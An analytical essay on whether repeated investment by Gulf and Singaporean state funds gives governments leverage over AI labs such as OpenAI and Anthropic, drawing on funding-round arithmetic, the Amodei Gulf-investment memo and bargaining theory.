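# Does repeated state funding give governments leverage over AI labs?

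## The concern and the case against it

A state fund is an investment fund that a government owns or directs. Some are sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's oil income or reserves. Others are companies that a state set up to invest in a single field, such as AI. Since 2024, several state funds have become regular investors in AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The main ones here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their models need enormous amounts of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run them). To pay for it, the labs have repeatedly raised money from investors, lately tens of billions of dollars at a time, and funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have kept buying shares.

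Repeated state funding may give governments leverage, meaning the ability to get a lab to do what it otherwise would not by offering or withholding something it needs. A lab that expects to ask its funders for more money has a reason to keep them happy, whatever their formal rights. The usual reply is that these funds own stakes too small to let them run the company.

### How a lab sells shares

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so it raises cash in funding rounds. The company agrees on a price with one or more lead investors, then issues new shares at that price to a group of buyers. Rounds are usually lettered in order, so a Series G comes just before a Series H.

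Investors express the price as a post-money valuation, which is the agreed value of the whole company just after the new money comes in. The share of the company that the new money buys is that money divided by the post-money valuation. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The investors in that round together got about 6.7% of the company, and one who put in $1 billion got roughly a tenth of one percent. Eight months earlier, when the valuation was $183 billion, $1 billion would have bought more than five times as much.

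New shares also dilute the old ones. Someone who held 1% of Anthropic before the May round and bought nothing in it held about 0.93% afterwards. Staying at 1% would have required another $650 million. Further investment from an existing shareholder is called follow-on funding, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has supplied a lot of it. Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), which carries the Emirati state news agency's account of the meeting, counts MGX's part in OpenAI's latest round as its fifth follow-on investment in the company. A fund can invest that often for ordinary reasons, such as keeping its percentage from shrinking. Repeated investment is necessary for the kind of leverage at issue here but does not prove that such leverage exists.

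Ownership is also different from control. A minority stake is a holding too small to outvote the other owners. Control rights are formal powers over the company, such as votes, board seats and vetoes. Ownership and control rights often go together, but legal agreements can separate them. An investor with 2% may have a contract that lets it block a sale of the company, and an investor with 20% may hold shares that carry no votes. Even an exact percentage is therefore a less reliable guide to who makes decisions than it seems.

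### The funds and who directs them

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, founded MGX in March 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has bought stakes in Anthropic and xAI. It answers to a council chaired by the Amir, Qatar's ruler, according to its entry in the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*. The Amir also appoints the fund's board, and did so again in March 2026 (The Peninsula, *Amir reconstitutes Board of Directors of Qatar Investment Authority*, 2026).

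Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister, chairs the board of the country's Public Investment Fund, according to PIF (2026). Under the law that governs the fund, board members are appointed by royal order. Humain, an AI company that the fund backs, has invested in xAI.

Of Singapore's two funds, GIC manages the government's reserves without owning them, while Temasek owns its portfolio and has the government as its only shareholder. The Ministry of Finance states in *Who manages the reserves?* that the government neither directs nor influences either fund's individual investments. Ministers sit on GIC's board, but the ministry leaves investment decisions to GIC's managers. Temasek's board has no government representative.

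The ministry is describing itself, so its assurance deserves some caution. Still, Singapore's arrangement does differ formally from the Gulf's. At MGX, the man who chairs the board that reviews its investments in labs also advises his country on national security. If the UAE wanted something from a lab, the same official would be involved in both the request and the funding, whereas in Singapore somebody would have to break published rules to combine the two.

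Outside investors may limit even MGX's ability to use its funding as political leverage. In July 2026 it raised $49 billion for a new fund, and Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reported interest from institutional and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. The more of the money that comes from outsiders who want a return, the more awkward it is for MGX to pass up a good investment to make a political point.

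### The Saudi refusal and the Amodei memo

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with a focus on safety, has left the fullest record of a lab's internal debate over this money. The record begins in March 2024, when FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling the Anthropic shares it had bought for $500 million in 2021, a 7.84% stake according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. Several sovereign wealth funds were interested. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic's founders had told the bankers they would not take Saudi money for national security reasons. The founders did not object to other state funds, including Mubadala, as relayed in PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. Mubadala later invested.

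The refusal is weak evidence that a lab can say no, because Anthropic gave up no money by refusing. The seller was FTX, the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers, and there were several other interested buyers. A later CNBC story, carried by NBC New York as *Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*, places the refusal in Anthropic's "last funding round" instead, which would mean Anthropic turned down money for itself. The earlier account is more detailed and is probably right.

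Sixteen months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a long Slack message that the company would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025. WIRED obtained it and made it public.

Amodei's reason was the "truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East", which he put at "easily $100B or more". He thought staying at the frontier of AI would be "substantially harder" without access to it. The amount he described exceeded Anthropic's valuation at the time, which was $61.5 billion after its most recent round raised $3.5 billion, according to The American Bazaar's report on the memo.

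He accepted that taking the money would enrich "dictators", but said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He expected charges of hypocrisy. In an essay the year before, he had written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Part of his defence was that rivals had already gone further. He said the industry had fallen into a "race to the bottom" over Gulf deals, and that Anthropic, having failed to stop it collectively, was stuck with it as a single company.

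He also distinguished between funding and hardware. He considered it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware, according to Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*. Selling Claude to customers in the region was, in his view, a "pure positive", provided Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on acceptable use.

He proposed a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries" that would give the investors no leverage over the company. But he wrote that the "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could still give them "some soft power" and make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". He also worried that raising the very largest sums "might be difficult without agreeing to some of these other things". His answer was "to see how much we can get without agreeing to these things"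 and to "hold firm if they ask".

The worry about the largest sums concerns an ordinary trade, in which a fund names a condition and the lab accepts it or takes less money. Soft power is different because it requires no condition or conversation. It comes from the lab's own hope that the fund will invest again. The contract for the current investment can deny the fund votes and board seats, but no term in it can remove that hope.

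Amodei wrote the memo for colleagues and conceded a point that didn't help his company, so it is better evidence than a press release. It shows that the head of a lab took the mechanism seriously before he took the money. But the memo predicted pressure that had not yet occurred, and its promise to hold firm may have been meant partly to reassure staff who disliked the plan. Anthropic did later take the money. In September 2025 it named QIA as a "significant" investor in its new round, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported. MGX co-led the February 2026 round.

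### Two claims that evidence could break

The dependence claim, a testable version of the concern, is that repeatedly needing state money makes a lab defer to the governments that provide it. If this is true, the labs that rely most on state money should concede the most. Their concessions should cluster in the months when a funding round is open and become rarer once they find other funders.

The argument against this concern is that a fund without votes, as one of many investors, can only sell its shares or decline to buy more. If so, labs should be able to refuse a fund's requests with little consequence. Funds that were refused should still invest in the next round because they want the returns, and labs with Gulf shareholders should behave about the same as labs without them.

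The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for taking Emirati money at all, but it accepts a version of the passive-holder claim. It concedes that MGX bought in late, at Series G and Series H, so its stake is probably small and its influence limited. The arithmetic above supports the inference that a late stake is small. But a small stake implies limited influence only if influence comes from shares already held. The soft power Amodei describes does not, since a fund that owned no shares could have it as long as the lab was hoping for its money.

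The passive-holder claim is stronger on selling, because the threat to sell is weak. Shares in a private company have no open market, and when FTX's stake in Anthropic was sold, Anthropic's founders had the right to challenge potential buyers. An unhappy fund might therefore need the lab's goodwill to sell its shares.

The fund's remaining option is to decline to buy more. Both claims accept that a fund can stay out of the next round, but they disagree about how much its absence would hurt the lab. If the fund is a pivotal investor, one without whom the round would fail or close on much worse terms, then its freedom to stay out gives it the leverage that the dependence claim describes. It has almost none if a dozen others would take its place. Its leverage therefore depends largely on the lab's outside option, the best the lab can do if the deal falls through. CNBC reported in 2024 that few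 venture funds had enough money for the multibillion-dollar cheques that Gulf funds could write easily, which suggests dependence. A stock-market listing would make dependence less likely by giving a lab a new source of cash, and in June 2026 Semafor expected all three labs to go public within the year.

### What would count as evidence

If a lab does something that a state investor would like, there are at least three possible explanations, and they support different conclusions.

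The clearest evidence of leverage is a lab meeting a state fund's demand. Showing this requires a request from the fund, a change at the lab, and some reason to think the lab would not have made the change anyway. Most cases are weakest on the third point. For example, a lab may want a data centre in Abu Dhabi for the electricity, regardless of who its shareholders are.

A lab's refusal of a fund's demand counts against leverage, but how much depends on what happened next. If the fund invested anyway, the demand had no force. If the fund withheld its money and the lab had to shrink its plans, the fund did have power, and the lab chose to accept the consequences of refusing. The Saudi episode of 2024 is a poor example of such a refusal, because Anthropic was turning away a prospective investor, not rejecting a demand from a shareholder whose further funding it was counting on.

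Anticipatory deference, where a lab adjusts before anyone asks, is hard to detect. The lab drops a plan or softens a statement because someone there can guess how investors in Doha or Abu Dhabi would react. Since nobody makes a request, there is none to leak. One would therefore expect an empty record of demands both if state funds had no influence and if they had so much that they never needed to ask. Only indirect evidence can distinguish the two, such as whether a lab's conduct changes as a funding round approaches or differs from that of a similar lab without state investors. Even then there are other explanations, since labs also adjust their conduct to suit the US government and their customers.

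These tests apply to three outcomes. Compute location, meaning where a lab puts its data centres, is the most concrete and the one on which Amodei set his limit. It is also the easiest to check, because data centres are large and companies tend to announce them.

Model behaviour covers what a model will say and what its maker lets people do with it. A government might care how Claude or ChatGPT answers questions about the country's political prisoners, or whether a lab's usage rules bar the country's security services from using a model to monitor dissidents. Outsiders can ask a model such questions, but they can seldom find out why an answer changed.

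Labs make most of their safety choices out of public view, such as how long to test a model before release or which dangers are serious enough to hold it back. A state fund would probably want a quicker release and an earlier return, but so would nearly any investor. Even if a lab clearly cut corners for its funders, it would be hard to show that a government in particular was responsible.

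## What bargaining theory predicts

Economists and sociologists have studied dependence on a funder for decades, though the funder is usually a bank or venture capitalist rather than a state fund. Much of their work implies that a funder can have power without voting rights. But the models rest on assumptions about money, information and motives, some of which fit a frontier lab much better than others.

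### Dependence as the source of power

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that people have power only over particular others, and have it because those others depend on them. He wrote this as Pab = Dba, meaning that the power of a over b equals the dependence of b on a. A party's dependence rises with how much it wants what the other can supply, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere.

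One of his examples was a home builder who needs a loan. The builder depends more on a loan agency the more he wants the house, and less if other agencies will lend. If a lab is the builder and MGX is the agency, the dependence claim is about how badly labs want the money, and the passive-holder claim is about how many others could supply it.

Funds also depend on labs for returns and a place in an important industry. On Emerson's account, this only partly answers the worry about leverage. He defined a power advantage as the difference between the two sides' power, but pointed out that equal power does not cancel out, because two parties who badly need each other can each strongly influence the other. A fund's need for the lab therefore gives the lab leverage without removing the fund's.

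Emerson also described how a weaker party can reduce the other side's leverage. A lab can train smaller models so that it needs less money, or it can seek other investors. It can give a fund prestige, for instance by naming it as a co-lead, so that the fund has more to lose from a quarrel. Or the labs can agree to refuse certain terms, so that the fund can't find another lab that will accept them. Amodei's memo described a failed attempt at such an agreement.

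An easier way to relieve the strain is what Emerson called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until giving in is less painful. Amodei's acceptance that Gulf money would enrich dictators could be an example, though it could also be an ordinary change of mind. Emerson warned that cost reduction leaves the imbalance unchanged, so the weaker party remains just as exposed to later demands.

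In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied these ideas to companies and other organisations, with case studies of government influence on Israeli managers and American defence contractors. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, an organisation's dependence on a supplier varies with how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over who gets it, and how concentrated control over it is. A resource is important in this sense, or "critical", if the organisation could not keep functioning without it, even if it makes up a tiny part of total spending, according to Nienhüser (2008) in *Resource Dependence Theory*.

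Labs clearly meet the condition on importance, because a lab that cannot pay for compute cannot train frontier models. MGX's board has discretion over where its money goes. The condition on concentration is doubtful, because money is interchangeable in a way that oil and rare minerals are not, and a lab can buy the same chips with anyone's dollars. The share of a lab's past funding that came from states is therefore a poor measure of dependence. A lab that raised 40% of its money from the Gulf could be quite independent if other investors were ready to replace that money, while a lab that raised 5% there could be in trouble if nobody else would supply it.

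Nienhüser also takes from Pfeffer and Salancik the point that an organisation that meets a demand makes further demands more likely, because others take the success as a sign that pressure works. On this view, a lab's early, easy concessions to a repeat funder deserve more attention than their size suggests. Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed overall, but finds that Pfeffer and Salancik describe many ways to respond to pressure without working out when an organisation will comply and when it will resist. Their theory is therefore more useful for identifying which labs a fund could press than for predicting which would give in.

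Emerson's theory and Pfeffer and Salancik's apply to any funder, but the economist Albert Hirschman wrote specifically about governments in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His main case was Nazi Germany, which bought a large part of the exports of smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. The economist Barry Eichengreen describes Hirschman's "influence effect" as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. This work grew into the field now called geoeconomics. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025) defines the field as the study of how governments use economic strength to influence foreign entities that they mostly do not control directly. That definition fits a state fund with a small stake in a lab reasonably well.

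Hirschman's mechanism requires that ending the relationship hurt one side much more than the other. The fund would probably lose little. Qatar's fund manages about $524 billion, so a $1 billion holding in a lab is about 0.2% of its assets, and losing it would barely affect the fund. The lab's position is less like Hirschman's case. A country that sold most of its crops to Germany could not find new buyers within a month, but a popular lab may be able to find new investors in that time.

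### What the contract leaves open

Amodei hoped to deal with the problem by contract. The economics of incomplete contracts explains why this helps and where it stops helping. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle decisions that will come up later, and every share agreement is incomplete in this way. For example, nobody drafting one in 2025 could have listed what a lab should do with the models it would have in 2027.

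Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should make the decisions that a contract leaves out. They imagined a founder with no money and a rich investor. The investor cares only about profit, but the founder also cares about other things, so at some point they will want different actions. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, describes an arrangement that can follow, in which the founder keeps control in some circumstances and the investor takes over in others, as a lender does when a borrower defaults. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the main result on such arrangements needs an extra condition, so the general idea is safer to apply than the exact solution.

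The assumption about founders fits the labs well. Anthropic's founders say they care about safety as well as profit, and no one running a frontier lab can pay for the compute without outside money. The assumption that investors care only about returns is much shakier. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he probably has other aims too.

Taken at face value, Aghion and Bolton's reasoning supports the passive-holder claim. Whoever has control makes the decisions that the contract leaves open, and a fund without votes or vetoes lacks that control. But the fund still makes one of those decisions, which is whether to invest again. Cash reserves can help the lab there. Bolton notes that even a founder whose investor has control may want to build up cash to persuade the investor to choose what the founder prefers. When the fund controls only its own next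 investment, the lab needs cash for a simpler reason, which is to survive if the fund doesn't invest.

### When a refusal frightens other investors

An existing investor who declines to buy more may harm a company more than the missing money alone would. Rajan (1992), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, studied banks that know their borrowers well. Such a bank can lend flexibly and stop projects from going wrong, but once a project has begun, it also gains bargaining power over the borrower's profit. If the bank stops lending, other lenders, who know less, may suspect that it has seen something bad, so the borrower will pay to keep it. Economists call it a hold-up when one side waits until the other has committed itself and then asks for better terms.

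Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, apply the same reasoning to start-ups. They write that if the existing venture capitalists don't invest in a later round, the "strong negative signal" would probably deter other investors. In practice, the company usually closes when its existing venture capitalists refuse.

Rajan's account fits a three-person start-up better than a frontier lab. His bank has power because it knows what outsiders do not, and a fund that joined Anthropic at Series G with no say in running it may know little that the other investors don't. Millions of people use the product, and rivals test it constantly. In *Informational Holdup by Venture Capital Syndicates*, Hong and Mella-Barral (2024) looked for evidence of hold-up in American venture rounds between 2010 and 2014. They reasoned that founders whom outsiders find hard to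 judge would protect themselves by choosing early investors of mixed experience, since a mixed group's refusal to reinvest is less damning. The founders' choices fitted this prediction in the first two rounds, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant from the third round on.

They also found that replacing investors is fairly common. In 19% of the rounds with several investors, none of those investors ever put money in again, but the company still raised more. That figure leaves out companies that raised nothing further, some of which may have failed because their investors left. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that companies normally fail when their existing investors refuse to reinvest.

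The reason for a refusal matters too. *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch* (Darmouni, 2020) examined American corporate loans from 2004 to 2010. Among firms that left their lender, those whose old lender had been hit harder by the financial crisis found a new one more easily. A one-standard-deviation increase in the old lender's exposure to the crisis was associated with a 20% higher chance of borrowing elsewhere. A natural explanation is that other lenders could blame the old bank, not the borrower, for the end of the relationship, though Darmouni warns that the correlation alone does not isolate this effect.

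A political dispute could serve as the same kind of excuse. If Abu Dhabi was publicly known to have stayed out of a round because the lab had declined to build a data centre there, other investors would learn very little about the lab from Abu Dhabi's absence. A government that wanted its absence to hurt the lab would have to keep the reason secret, and the lab would have a strong incentive to leak it. But if the dispute itself lost the lab business, for example by cutting it off from Gulf customers, investors would be right to pay less for its shares.

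A lab could also insure itself by raising more than it needs or arranging a credit line in advance. Inderst and Vladimirov (2016) studied investors whose continued backing reassures others, and concluded that such insurance is the better choice only for small investments that outsiders can judge fairly easily. Frontier AI requires large investments, and outsiders disagree greatly about what it is worth.

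### Why investors pay in stages

*Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) explains paying in stages as a way to protect investors from founders, rather than to keep founders obedient. In the model, once the investor has paid, the founder can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts a smaller share, and the founder cannot credibly promise not to do this. An investor who expects this threat may refuse to fund even a good project all at once. Paying in stages helps because the early money builds up assets that the investor could use or sell if the founder left, which makes the later payments safer.

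If Neher is right, a long series of rounds can be a sign that the founders are strong, which complicates the dependence claim. Meng found evidence for this in American venture capital, where founders with better opportunities elsewhere received their money in smaller amounts and at shorter intervals. To get closer to cause and effect, Meng used state rules on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a rival.

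The labs fit some of Neher's assumptions better than others. Their leading researchers could raise money for a new company within weeks, which is the threat Neher had in mind. Their assets fit less well. A trained model is worth something without the people who made it, but it goes out of date within months, and rented computing time is worth nothing once used. The labs also raised money repeatedly because they kept needing more compute than they had planned for, not just to reassure investors.

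Fluck and colleagues use a model of two funding rounds to show that staging can still hurt the founder. If a single investor can dictate the terms of the second round, the founder expects to lose part of the company and puts in less effort from the start. In many of the cases they computed, both sides would have done better if the investor had paid everything at the beginning. Opening the second round to competing investors solves the problem. The original investor also gains, because the company becomes valuable enough to make up for their smaller share.

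So a fund that wants only returns has some reason to welcome rival bidders in the next round. A fund that used its position to keep them out would give up money, and one possible reason to do so is to gain power over the lab.

### A $20 billion round

Suppose a lab needs to raise $20 billion, and a state fund that already owns 2% of the lab was going to supply $5 billion of it. With the fund taking part, the lab can sell shares at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion and gives up 1.6% of the company. Without the fund, it has to offer the remaining investors a lower price, so it raises the $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion and gives up 2.0%.

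The table uses invented numbers to show who loses what. "True value" means what the company is worth after the round, which may differ from the price investors paid. The last column covers only the shares the fund owned before the round.

| What happens | True value of the lab | Share sold | Worth of existing owners' shares | Worth of the fund's old stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund invests | $1,250bn | 1.6% | $1,230bn | $24.6bn |
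| It refuses, and only the price worsens | $1,250bn | 2.0% | $1,225bn | $24.5bn |
| It refuses, and the lab's value really falls | $1,000bn | 2.0% | $980bn | $19.6bn |
| It refuses, and nobody replaces its $5bn | $1,235bn | 1.2% | $1,220bn | $24.4bn |

If losing the fund only lowers the price at which the lab sells its shares, the lab is worth as much as before, but its owners give up an extra 0.4% of it. That stake is worth $5 billion and goes to the new investors, who get $25 billion of shares for $20 billion. A lab that cared only about its owners' money would therefore make concessions costing them up to $5 billion to keep the fund in.

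The $5 billion cap is a real limit on some demands, since putting a huge data centre in the wrong country could easily cost more. But softening what a chatbot tells people about one country's prisons, or dropping a line from the lab's usage rules, would cost the lab almost no money, so the cap doesn't rule out such concessions. If a lab refuses them, it does so because its leaders, staff or customers object.

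The fund, meanwhile, loses very little. Its old stake shrinks slightly more than it would have done, which costs it $0.1 billion.

The lab has much more to lose if investors and customers take the refusal as bad news and its value drops to $1 trillion. Credit Suisse suffered a similar loss of confidence in March 2023, when its largest shareholder, a Saudi bank, ruled out investing more. In the example, the existing owners lose $250 billion between them, so the $5 billion cap no longer applies and the lab might agree to almost anything. But the fund itself loses $5 billion. And if the fund refused because it had found a real weakness, a concession would only delay others from finding it.

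In both cases the other owners lose $49 for every $1 the fund loses, because the fund owns 2% of the company. With a 10% stake, it would lose $1 for every $9 they lost. A smaller stake therefore makes it cheaper for a fund to carry out a threat, even though it also gives the fund fewer votes, which is the usual reason for thinking that state funds have little say.

Missing a good investment may be a bigger cost to the fund. Someone who put $1 billion into Anthropic at its $183 billion valuation in September 2025 had shares worth more than $4 billion on paper by May 2026, even after dilution. An investor who withheld the same amount to make a point would have given up more than $3 billion in paper gains, less whatever the money earned elsewhere.

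### Would the fund carry out the threat?

Suppose the fund says it will not invest unless the lab makes a concession, and the lab refuses. Staying out will not win the concession now and will leave the fund worse off than if it invested, so a fund that considered only this round would invest anyway. A lab that understood this could refuse every time.

MGX's future dealings with AI labs can make its threat credible. It has stakes in three labs, so it could reasonably accept a loss today if doing so made all of them take its next request more seriously. That reputation may be worth a loss of $0.1 billion, but not one of $5 billion, or a smaller loss with a few billion dollars of missed profit on top. The threat is therefore easiest to believe when carrying it out would do the least damage. The lab has most reason to worry if the fund can hurt it badly while having little of its own at stake,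 which could happen if the fund had already sold most of its shares or doubted that the new ones were a good buy.

Concern for its reputation can also discourage a state fund from threatening to withdraw. Chemmanur and Fulghieri (1994), in *Reputation, Renegotiation, and the Choice between Bank Loans and Publicly Traded Debt*, model banks that deal with many borrowers over time and so want to be known for making sound decisions when a borrower is in trouble. A state fund is in a similar position, because if founders came to believe that it pulled out of good companies for political reasons, the best founders would seek funding elsewhere first. The threat is therefore worth making only if the fund cares more about being feared by labs than about attracting other companies.

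The term "pivotal investor" best fits the case where nobody replaces the money. The lab raises $15 billion and cuts $5 billion of compute. Under the table's assumption that this compute would have added $15 billion to the lab's value, the owners are $10 billion worse off after counting the $5 billion they did not have to raise. The most the lab would concede doubles, while the fund still loses only $0.2 billion.

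Even that may be an understatement, because a lab that can pay for only three-quarters of a training run might end up with a model that nobody chooses over a competitor's. The loss would then be closer to the $250 billion end of the range. But the lab might instead borrow the missing $5 billion, or start the run a few months late, and lose very little. We can't tell from the example which would happen, but we can see that the outcome depends much more on what the lab can do about the last few billion dollars than on how much of the company the fund owns.

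### Changing the assumptions

Competition between state funds quickly reduces each fund's leverage. Suppose the Qatari fund would take MGX's place if MGX dropped out, and the valuation would slip only to $1.24 trillion. The lab's owners would then lose about $0.16 billion instead of $5 billion, so MGX could demand almost nothing. But competition protects the lab only where the funds want different things. A lab can play Doha off against Abu Dhabi over where to build a data centre, but not over a model's criticism of Gulf monarchies if all those monarchies would like less of it.

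If the funds acted together, the lab would lose that alternative. Emerson expected the same outcome when weaker parties unite against a stronger one, though here the stronger parties would be uniting. The funds would find it hard to stay united, because each might want the same data centre in its own country, and each would be tempted to leave the group and buy at the reduced price. At a $1 trillion valuation, $5 billion buys shares worth $6.25 billion if the lab's true value has not changed.

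A fund loses less by refusing a lab if it also owns stakes in the lab's rivals. In the earlier case, the lab lost $250 billion of value and the fund lost $5 billion. If $100 billion of that value moved to a competitor in which the fund also owned 2%, the fund would get $2 billion back and lose $3 billion overall. If all $250 billion moved to such competitors, it would lose nothing. MGX is closer to this position than an investor with a stake in only one lab.

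A state that wants a political concession more than returns doesn't fit Aghion and Bolton's assumption about investors. Refusing to invest still wouldn't get the state its concession, however much it wants the concession, so the threat to refuse again depends on later rounds. Paying for the concession is more direct. A government that valued a favour at $1 billion could overpay for its shares by up to that amount, and a lab that could do the favour at a cost of $0.5 billion would gain from any overpayment above its cost. Neither side would need to threaten the other, and to outsiders the state would look like an enthusiastic investor paying a high price.

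A lab can benefit from the option to list on a stock exchange even if it never lists. If it could go public at $1.2 trillion, private investors can't push its valuation much below that. The lab loses this advantage when markets fall, which is also when private money is scarce and a fund with oil revenue is most useful. Listing would also let the fund sell its shares whenever it liked. That would make a threat to sell easier to carry out, but the fund would be selling to willing buyers.

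### What each version would look like

Emerson observed that power becomes visible only when one side makes a demand the other dislikes. Lab investors seldom publish their demands, so most of the evidence has to come from prices, who takes part in funding rounds, and what happens afterwards.

If losing a fund only lowers the lab's valuation, the round should still raise the full amount, and any concessions the lab makes should be minor. If other investors treat the fund's absence as bad news, they should pull out after it does, and labs can be expected to work to get at least a token sum from every earlier backer. If nobody can replace the fund, the round should fall short and the lab should delay or shrink a compute project. This is the case in which a lab might make a major concession, such as moving a data centre.

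If state funds compete, one of them should be able to skip a funding round without visibly affecting the price, and labs should concede only what all the funds want. If the funds coordinate, several should make the same request or skip the same round. A fund that uses its stakes in rival labs for leverage should move money to a competitor after one lab refuses its request. A state that puts politics first should sometimes pay more than private investors for the same shares, or stay out of rounds that nearly everyone expects to be profitable. If labs' dependence on state funding causes any of these effects, they should fade once a lab can go public and return if the market for new listings closes.

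If Neher's account is right, the contracts should show it. An investor who fears the founders would pay in tranches, which are parts of a promised investment that arrive later and often only if conditions are met. The conditions would be that key people stay and the business hits its targets. A tranche that depended on where the lab built its data centres would instead be very direct evidence of leverage.

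If a lab refused a fund's request and the fund still invested in the next round on the same terms as everyone else, that one case would be weak evidence for the passive-holder claim, because it could be luck or courtesy. Several such cases, including some from a period when the lab was short of money, would be hard to reconcile with the dependence claim.

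## What the funding records show about dependence

When a lab closes a funding round, it usually announces the total and names the investors, but not how much each invested. Nearly every announcement therefore omits the figure that matters most for leverage, how much a state fund contributed to that round, though other figures sometimes put a limit on it. How badly a lab needed the money also depends on its cash and losses. Anthropic published these figures in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. OpenAI has filed its accounts confidentially with the US regulator, so outsiders know them mainly through press reports.

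### What a "co-lead" paid

OpenAI closed its largest funding round on 31 March 2026, raising $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) named six co-leads: the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, MGX, the venture firm a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price. MGX's inclusion among the six does not establish that it supplied a sixth of the money, or about $20 billion.

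MGX can have supplied at most $9 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). heise online's *Record Funding* attributes the remaining $12 billion to investment firms and wealthy individuals. The individuals supplied more than $3 billion, and the rest came from MGX, the four other co-leads, Microsoft and 19 further institutions that OpenAI named, including Temasek. An equal split among these 25 investors would have been at most $360 million each. If MGX had provided the whole $9 billion, that would be 7% of the round and would buy about 1% of the company.

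MGX co-led a smaller deal within the larger round. A week before the round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising about $10 billion from venture investors, with MGX and four others as co-leads. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised SoftBank, used "co-lead" for SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon, which together promised $110 billion. So both groups were called co-leads in what OpenAI announced as one round, though one put in about eleven times as much as the other.

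Anthropic's titles for its investors don't show how much each one paid, either. MGX co-led its $30 billion round in February 2026. In May, four investment firms led a $65 billion round and six more, including GIC, co-led it, while Anthropic (2026) listed MGX among 18 "significant investors". MGX could still have paid more in May than in February, since the round was more than twice the size. Anthropic did not list QIA, although Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that it had invested again.

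A title is therefore weak evidence that the lab wants to please the fund, and almost no evidence of how much the lab needs the fund's money.

### OpenAI in March and in the autumn

MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly as OpenAI's valuation has risen. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024 and $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) described MGX's part in the March 2025 round as an "additional major investment" but did not give the amount.

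In October 2025 MGX joined another $6.6 billion deal, at a valuation of about $500 billion. OpenAI received none of the money because employees and early investors were selling their own shares, according to Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* (2025). Such a sale can help a lab keep its staff by letting them turn shares into cash, but it doesn't fund compute. If MGX's five follow-on investments include this one, the count overstates how often the fund has supplied OpenAI with new capital.

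OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the Middle East in January to line up investors for a round of $50 billion or more and met some of Abu Dhabi's leading state-backed funds, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). Ten weeks later, in March, OpenAI had commitments for more than twice that amount, 90% of it from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The Gulf funds may have offered less than Altman wanted, or he may no longer have needed them once Amazon had agreed. Either way, the March round didn't depend on any state fund, because it would still have been OpenAI's largest by far without the entire $12 billion from smaller investors.

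But some of the March money is conditional. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. According to heise online, that milestone is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Excluding that $35 billion, the round was worth $87 billion. OpenAI also had an unused $4.7 billion credit line.

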